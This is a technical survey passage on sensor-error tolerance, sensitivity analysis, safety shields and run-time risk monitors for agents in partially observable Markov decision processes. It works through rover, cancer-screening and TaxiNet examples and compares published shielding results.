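The first case study extends the sand example to a rover on a grid of 3 by 5 cells. With an acceptable loss of 20%, the algorithm returned δ = 0.2, so each measurement of the sand can be wrong up to 21% of the time instead of 1%. Kraske and colleagues then simulated 10,000 trips with the worst allowed sensor. When the sand was passable, the rover took the detour more often but still reached its target. When it was impassable, the rover drove into it more often and got stuck, which accounted for the loss.

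The second study concerns a policy for cancer screening. The test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. In the nominal model, the policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years. The tolerance reaches δ = 1 when the acceptable loss is about 48 years, so even the worst possible test would reduce the total by no more than that. One reason is that the policy waits at least four times before each test, and the test result cannot affect the value of those periods.

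The third study compares two policies for inspecting parts, half of which are faulty. One uses a machine that is right 99% of the time and the other a machine that is right 90.2% of the time, but both initially let through about one faulty part in 100. For the same acceptable share of faulty parts, up to about one half, the policy designed for the worse machine tolerates much more measurement error. Two policies with the same nominal performance can therefore tolerate very different amounts of sensor ageing, and a designer can use δ to choose between them.

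### What a single δ leaves out

Each tolerance applies to only one requirement. The rover that stops at the first light tolerates δ = 0.268 if stranding is the only concern. At this δ, the false-alarm rate could also rise to 0.318, and the rover might then reach base on only 31% of trips, down from 83%. If it must reach base with probability at least 0.75, it tolerates a δ of only about 0.03.

A single tolerance number also doesn't show which sensor errors matter. For stranding, the false-alarm rate could take any value without breaking the limit, as long as the detection rate stayed at 0.9. The tolerance of 0.268 is due almost entirely to missed failures. Kraske and colleagues list this missing information as a limitation.

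Partial derivatives can supply it. If x is the vector of values and P the matrix of transition probabilities, the derivative with respect to a parameter v satisfies

∂x/∂v = P (∂x/∂v) + (∂P/∂v) x

This is another system of linear equations, with the same matrix P as the original. For the first-light rover in the nominal model, raising the miss rate by 0.01 adds about 0.000114 to the probability of being stranded, while lowering the false-alarm rate by 0.01 adds only 0.00001.

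*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) computes such derivatives for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. In its example, a vehicle may slip on five types of terrain. The derivative of the expected number of steps with respect to the probability of slipping is 22.96 for one type of terrain and 0 for another, because the vehicle never crosses it.

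Another measurement can be more useful for a less influential probability that has fewer samples. In this example, the vehicle already had 60 samples from the most influential terrain, and one more would lower the upper bound on the expected number of steps by only 0.07. Another terrain had a smaller derivative (16.00) but only 12 samples, and one more there would lower the bound by 2.74. Engineers with limited time for sensor tests should likewise look for readings that are both influential and poorly known.

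The analysis also assumes that the transition model is exact. If the rover's motor actually fails with probability 0.02 per move, the tolerance for a stranding limit of 0.005 shrinks from 0.268 to 0.11. A rover whose light had degraded to a detection rate of 0.632, which the original tolerance allows, could then be stranded with probability 0.0099, about twice the limit.

The most serious gap in this analysis is that readings the nominal model treats as impossible stay impossible whatever δ is. Suppose engineers never saw a false alarm in testing and entered 0 for its probability. The first-light rover would then appear to reach base on at least 97% of trips even with δ = 1, although a false-alarm rate of 0.05 reduces this to 83%. If they had entered 0.0001 instead, the analysis would have allowed the rate to rise by the full δ. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' table for TaxiNet's position readings,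 8 of the 25 entries are 0, so engineers would need to replace these with small positive numbers before using this analysis.

The tolerance may also exclude a sensor that breaks completely. A burned-out bulb lowers the rover's detection rate from 0.9 to 0, and if ε is above 0, even δ = 1 does not include this case. A tolerance of 0.268 also does not cover persistent misses, such as those from a bulb that is dead on one trip in ten, even though the average detection rate can still be 0.9.

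## Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs

A tolerance such as δ = 0.268 applies only to the controller that the engineers analysed. Many agents choose their actions with an online planner or a neural network that is too complicated to check in advance. A shield makes such an agent safer by filtering its choices. At each step, the shield uses the agent's latest action and sensor reading to update its own record of the situation, then works out which available actions are safe enough. The agent may choose any of these.

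### Tracking only what is possible

The simplest record is the belief support, the set of states with a probability above zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds its shield on this set. The shield doesn't need probabilities to update the set. It follows every transition that the latest action could cause, then removes the states that could not have produced the sensor reading.

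The agent must reach a goal with probability 1 and an unsafe state with probability 0. A belief support is "winning" if some policy achieves this from every state in it, and the shield allows an action only if every possible reading leads to a winning support. Engineers compute a set of winning supports, called a winning region, before the mission. This can take exponential time, but it took between 2 and 167 seconds for Carr and colleagues' six test models, which had up to 5,976 states.

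Suppose both "at base" and "stopped" count as goals for the rover. A failed motor stays in the support after every move, because working and failed motors can both produce either reading. The shield therefore allows two moves and then only "stop", as it does under the absolute ban on stranding.

It would make the same decision if the motor failed once in a billion moves. For the whole trip, it blocks any action that is unsafe with a failed motor, no matter how often the light stays off.

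Ignoring probabilities also has an advantage. As *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) stresses, the winning region does not depend on the transition probabilities, so a wrong estimate of the failure rate does no harm. The shield remains valid as long as the model and the real system have the same possible transitions. If the requirement is only to avoid unsafe states, the model may also contain transitions that do not exist in reality, but it must not lack any that do. (One sentence in Carr and colleagues' paper states this condition the wrong way round, but their formal definition is correct.)

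Extra transitions can be harmful if the agent must also reach a goal. Suppose the model assumes that a charging plug connects on some attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to succeed. If the plug is broken, the shield may lead the agent to a charger it can never use.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield with agents that learn by trial and error. The table shows how many of one learning algorithm's 5,000 training episodes per task ended in an unsafe state, averaged over six tasks.

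| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also often sped up learning. In a maze with traps, an agent that picked random actions crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. But the unshielded agent did better on a refuelling task with very short episodes. It often reached the goal within 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded agent kept turning back to refuel and never arrived in time.

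### The charge that each action requires

A support-based shield can track battery charge by including it in the state, but the model then grows with the battery's capacity. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) avoids this by computing a threshold τ(B, a) for each belief support B and action a. The threshold is the smallest charge with which the agent can take the action and still reach a goal with probability 1 without ever running out. The shield allows the action if the agent has at least that much charge.

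The agent therefore needs a gauge it can read. If the gauge can be wrong by up to ε, engineers can subtract ε from each reading so that the result never exceeds the true value.

Suppose the rover had such a gauge and only base counted as a goal. The threshold for driving starts at 8 units, the battery size found earlier, and falls by 2 with each move. With a 6-unit battery, the shield would block the trip. A charging station anywhere along the route would solve the problem. With a station halfway, for example, the rover needs at most 4 units to reach it and 4 more to reach base.

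In general, the algorithm finds the thresholds in four steps:

1. Build a fully visible model in which each state is a pair, consisting of a belief support and one state from it. The second part, called a token, ensures that a path to the goal in this model is also a possible path in reality.
2. For each pair, compute the smallest charge that gives the agent some chance of reaching a goal and no risk of running out. Blahoudek and colleagues' method for visible states does this.
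3. If no amount of charge is enough at some charging station, cancel recharging there for every token in the same support. Return to step 2 until there is nothing left to cancel.
4. For each support and action, find the highest threshold among the supports that could follow and add the charge that the action uses. If the result exceeds the battery's capacity, block the action. At a charging station, the agent refills before it moves, so any action that a full battery can cover has a threshold of 0.

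The third step makes reaching the goal certain rather than merely possible. The second step alone would treat a station with no route to the goal as safe, because an agent there could recharge forever. Once the algorithm cancels recharging at that station, an agent that enters will eventually run out of energy, so the next round treats the station as dangerous. Every remaining station offers some chance of reaching the goal, and the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

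Ajdarów and colleagues prove that the resulting shield blocks every action that risks running out of charge or losing the certainty of reaching a goal, but no action that a safe policy could use. The number of supports can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

The experiments combined the shield with Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), an online planner that simulates many possible futures before each step and picks the action with the best average result. Each row of the table summarises 100 runs with the shield and 100 without.

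| Task | States | Did not run out: shield / no shield | Reached goal: shield / no shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 by 8 grid | 64 | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 by 20 grid | 400 | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 22,434 | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% |

On the underwater grids, the shield also helped the planner find the goal, probably because it ruled out large areas from which the vehicle could not return. In Manhattan, a quick route carries a small risk of running out. The unshielded planner took that route, while the shielded one made slower progress and reached its goal less often within the time allowed.

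Computing the shield took about eight minutes for the largest grid and one minute for Manhattan. On the largest grid, each decision took 34 seconds with the shield and 29 without, so the planner accounted for most of the time.

### Checking particles instead of the exact set

Ajdarów and colleagues' planner tracks the exact belief support. POMCP normally approximates the belief with particles, and Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) apply a support-based shield to these particles in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. They compare two methods. Prior pruning removes unsafe actions from the current step before the planner starts its simulations. On-the-fly backtracking also checks later actions inside each simulation.

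In their example, a robot on a slippery grid moves either one or two cells when it tries to go east. It may be in cell 2 or 3 of a row with an obstacle in cell 5. Moving east could take it from cell 3 to cell 5, so both methods block that action. Another advantage of backtracking is that the planner does not judge the current action by futures in which it later takes a forbidden one.

To handle large models, Sheng and colleagues divide them into parts, such as the rooms of a building. They compute a winning region for the room with the goal, then treat safe entrances to that room as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on. The result can be smaller than the winning region of the whole building, because it may exclude a route that leaves a room and comes back.

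The table shows average results over ten runs with these divided shields. Reaching the target earns 1,000.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with prior pruning | Reward with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling, 9 by 9 grid | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuelling, 12 by 12 grid | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rock collecting, 9 by 9 grid | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

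No shielded run entered an unsafe state. For the last two problems, computing a single shield for the whole model took longer than the one-hour limit. Backtracking earned far more reward than prior pruning, but on the rock problem, staying safe still reduced the reward by almost half.

These results are not a guarantee, because particles can miss a rare state, such as one caused by a sudden failure. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this for prior pruning, which they say needs a sufficiently large set of particles. After two moves with the light off, the rover's belief gives a failed motor a probability of 0.0012. If a planner draws 1,000 particles from this belief, there is a 31% chance that none of them has a failed motor, and the shield would then allow the third move. With 10,000 particles, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000. Backtracking has a similar weakness, since it can block an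 action only after a simulation has produced the dangerous outcome.

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) takes a less formal approach, in which experts describe the behaviour they expect and the shield blocks actions that do not fit. Sheng and colleagues cite one such rule, which lets a robot move fast only if the probability of clutter ahead is below 7%. The rule accounts for probabilities, but its safety depends on the quality of the experts' description.

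### Weighing the possibilities

Scarbro and Mangal's shield for interval POMDPs uses the probabilities that a support-based shield discards. It starts from a rule Ω for an agent that can see its true state. In each state s, the rule allows a set of actions Ω(s), usually those that keep the agent within a chosen set of safe states with probability at least γ. An action's score is the total probability that the belief assigns to the states where Ω allows it.

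Since the sensor's probabilities are uncertain, the shield tracks a whole set of possible beliefs, called an envelope. It admits action a only if

min over beliefs b in the envelope of Σₛ b(s) × [a ∈ Ω(s)] ≥ β

The sum is the action's score, and β is a threshold that the engineers choose.

Suppose the rover faces a steep slope after its first move, and Ω allows the climb only with a healthy motor. If the light has come on, the nominal belief in failure is 0.154, so the climb scores 0.846. With the wide intervals used earlier, this belief can reach 0.595, which lowers the score to 0.405. With β = 0.8, a shield that tracks only the nominal belief allows the climb, while the interval shield blocks it.

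The 0.405 includes uncertainty about the motor's failure rate, but Scarbro and Mangal assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. If the failure rate is exactly 0.01 and only the light's two rates are uncertain, the belief in failure lies between 0.066 and 0.324. The worst score is then 0.676, which is still too low.

### Updating the envelope with linear programs

The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with each reading. Scarbro and Mangal therefore store only a lower and an upper bound on the belief in each state. For a belief b within these bounds, the usual update after action a and reading o has three stages:

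1. Movement: y(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).
2. Reading: u(s) = w(s) × y(s), where w(s) is any value that the intervals allow for O(s, o).
3. Scaling: b′(s) = u(s) / Σ u.

The first stage is linear, but the second multiplies two unknowns and the third divides by one. To replace the product, suppose y lies between L and U, and w between w⁻ and w⁺. Then (y − L)(w − w⁻) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

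wy ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻

The right side is linear in y and w. The other three combinations of bounds give similar inequalities, and the four together are called a McCormick envelope. They allow every true value of the product and some false ones, so the bounds may be too wide but never too narrow.

The method removes the division with the Charnes–Cooper transformation, which multiplies all the variables by a common factor chosen so that the scaled values of u add up to 1. Linear programs can then find the smallest and largest possible new belief in each state, and these become the new bounds. For each action, one more linear program finds that action's worst score.

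For the rover's motor, which has only two conditions, these bounds are exact at each step. Suppose the rover avoids the slope after the first light and makes an ordinary move instead. The move raises the bounds on the belief in failure from 0.066 and 0.324 to 0.075 and 0.331. The light then stays off, which lowers the bounds to 0.004 and 0.142. A climb now has a worst score of 0.858, so the shield allows it.

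The upper bound of 0.142 assumes that the light's detection rate was 0.95 for the first reading and 0.7 for the second. If the rates stay fixed, the highest possible belief is 0.101. The shield allows the rates to change between readings, which makes it more cautious but means it doesn't have to reprocess the whole history at each step.

### Results on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing problem, and on three other problems. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with obstacles. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. In Refuel, a robot must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel. A neural network chose the actions. If the shield blocked its choice, a random admissible action replaced it. If the shield blocked every action, the run ended as "stuck".

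They compared the envelope with a support-based shield, a shield that tracks only the nominal belief, and a version that needs less computation and tracks 500 sampled beliefs. Each entry below gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. The remaining runs finished safely. Each threshold β is the one that gave the fewest failures. For each run, they drew the sensor's probabilities at random from the intervals.

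| Problem | States | Readings | Support-based | Nominal belief | Sampled beliefs | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 9 / 91 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 21.5 |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 1 / 99 | 16 / 52.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 5.5 / 80.5 |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | Not feasible |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | Not feasible | 0 / 84 | 0 / 100 | Not feasible |

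On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the envelope reduced failures compared with the nominal belief but left more runs stuck. The support-based shield was almost useless on both, because nearly every support contained states that require conflicting actions. On CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly mattered.

A failure rate of 25.5% is still very high for a safety device. Scarbro and Mangal attribute it to the difficulty of the task. TaxiNet's readings often leave several positions plausible, and a shield cannot add the missing information.

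With β instead chosen to maximise the share of runs that finished safely, the nominal-belief shield did best on TaxiNet, with 63% against 53% for the envelope. On Refuel, a shield that used only the latest reading finished 97% of runs safely and failed on 3%. Extra caution had left many runs stuck that would otherwise have finished safely.

The sound version, which uses the envelope, does not scale to the larger models. On TaxiNet, one decision took 83 milliseconds with the envelope, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and about 9 microseconds with the nominal belief. On Refuel, the envelope was infeasible and sampling took 384 milliseconds. Sampling has no comparable guarantee, because the sample may not include the worst possible belief.

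### When no action passes

The interval shield can block every action even when every state has a safe one. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be left or right of the centre line. Steering right is safe in the first case and steering left in the second, so each action scores 0.5 and neither passes a threshold of 0.8. The shield checks only the current step, so it may allow an action that leads to this situation.

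A winning region prevents such dead ends. Every support in it has a policy that stays within the region, so the shield always allows at least one action. This is why Carr and colleagues include reaching the goal in the requirement. They warn that a shield designed only to avoid unsafe states can block every action. But the region may be empty, as it was for TaxiNet, in which case engineers at least learn before the mission that no absolute guarantee is possible.

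If the shield blocks every action during a mission, the agent needs a fallback. The rover can stop and wait, and a taxiing aircraft can brake, but an aircraft in flight must still choose an action. It could take the one with the best worst-case score. That may be sensible, but Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee would no longer apply, because it covers only actions that the shield admits.

Which shield is safer depends on how often stuck runs go on to fail. On Obstacle, the envelope shield's failure rate was 10.5 percentage points lower than the nominal-belief shield's, but its rate of stuck runs was 28 points higher. If more than 37.5% of stuck runs went on to fail, the nominal-belief shield would be safer.

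### Small risks add up

A shield that allows no risk at any step allows none over the whole mission, so the support-based and resource shields do not have this problem. The interval shield accepts some risk each time. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the true sensor probabilities lie within the intervals, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

β bounds the probability that Ω allows the action in the true state, and γ bounds the probability that an action allowed by Ω keeps the agent safe. The intervals contain the true probabilities only with the confidence level the engineers chose when building them.

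In all four test problems γ was 1, but the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure still fell quickly as the number of steps grew. Over TaxiNet's 20 steps, it was 35.8% with β = 0.95 and 3.9% with β = 0.85, while the aircraft avoided failure in 66% and 56.5% of runs, respectively. The bound held in both cases but was pessimistic, because it assumes the highest allowed risk at every step.

Guaranteeing 95% safety over 20 steps would require β = 0.9974. That threshold would block the rover's climb even if the light stayed off after the first move, because the belief in failure could still be as high as 0.0034, which gives a worst score of 0.9966.

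A shield could give a better guarantee by recording each action's actual risk. Suppose the rover climbs one slope and makes three ordinary moves that are safe in either condition. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a guarantee of only 0.792⁴ = 0.39 for the four moves. But only the climb is risky, so the true guarantee is 0.792. The shield could then block any action that would push the trip's total risk over a set limit.

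### Monitors that estimate the current risk

A run-time monitor checks the sensor readings and raises an alarm when the risk gets too high, but another part of the system handles the response. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft detects the vehicle only through an imprecise sensor, and the probabilities of the driver's choices about where to go are unknown.

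Let r(s) be the risk in state s, such as the probability of a crash within the next ten steps. The monitor computes the highest average risk that is consistent with the readings:

R = max over σ of Σ_π Pr_σ(π | readings) × r(last state of π)

Here σ is a rule for the driver's choices, and π runs over the possible paths. The monitor could update a single belief if there were no unknown choices, but with them each rule can lead to a different belief, and the number of beliefs that matter can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues construct a family of models in which 41 states lead to about a million such beliefs.

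Discarding small probabilities is an unsafe shortcut. In one example, the monitor drops a state with probability 1/4, and the next reading is possible only from that state. The monitor would then assign probability zero to a reading it has just received.

A model checker can search for the worst rule directly. It copies the model once for each reading so far and sends every path that disagrees with a reading back to the start. Only paths that match all the readings can reach the end, so the highest probability of ending in danger is the risk R. For a rover that drives on after two lights in a row, only 1.1% of paths match, and 77.7% of those end with the rover stranded. The calculation takes polynomial time, but the copied model grows with every reading, so a long mission needs more and more memory unless the monitor uses only recent readings.

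*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) considers the case where the model is uncertain. It calls a monitor "cautious" if it never estimates the risk to be lower than an ideal monitor would. Even the ideal monitor can misjudge a particular situation, because it has only the readings, not the true state.

### When a failure removes the fallback

An alarm helps only if the agent can still respond to it. The support-based shield let the rover make two moves because it could stop afterwards. Suppose the stop command can also fail, so that the rover keeps driving. The shield's guarantee requires the model to include every transition that can really occur, so it does not hold for a model that omits this failure.

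If the stop command fails independently on 1% of trips, the shielded rover is stranded with probability 0.01 × 0.0199, or about 0.0002, instead of 0. If one motor failure in five also disables the stop command, for example because both share a power supply, the probability is 0.2 × 0.0199, or about 0.0040. That is 20 times as high, because the stop command now fails in 20% of motor failures instead of 1%.

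Adding the failure to the model restores the guarantee but can make the shield useless. If the stop command could break during any move, the support-based shield would block even the first move, because the rover might be unable to stop before it was stranded. The interval shield could take the probability of this failure into account, but engineers would have to know that probability exactly and recompute Ω without assuming that the rover can always stop.

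The resource shield depends on its charging stations in the same way. With a station halfway, the shield lets the rover set out with 6 units. If the motor fails on the first move, the rover reaches the station with 2 units and cannot get home if the station is out of order.

If nobody knows how likely such a failure is, engineers can use a multi-environment model. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that the environments in such a model may differ in which transitions exist, not just in their probabilities. The stop command could work in one environment and be broken in another, and the shield would have to be safe in both. A brake test before departure would rule out the second environment, but the brake could still fail on the way.
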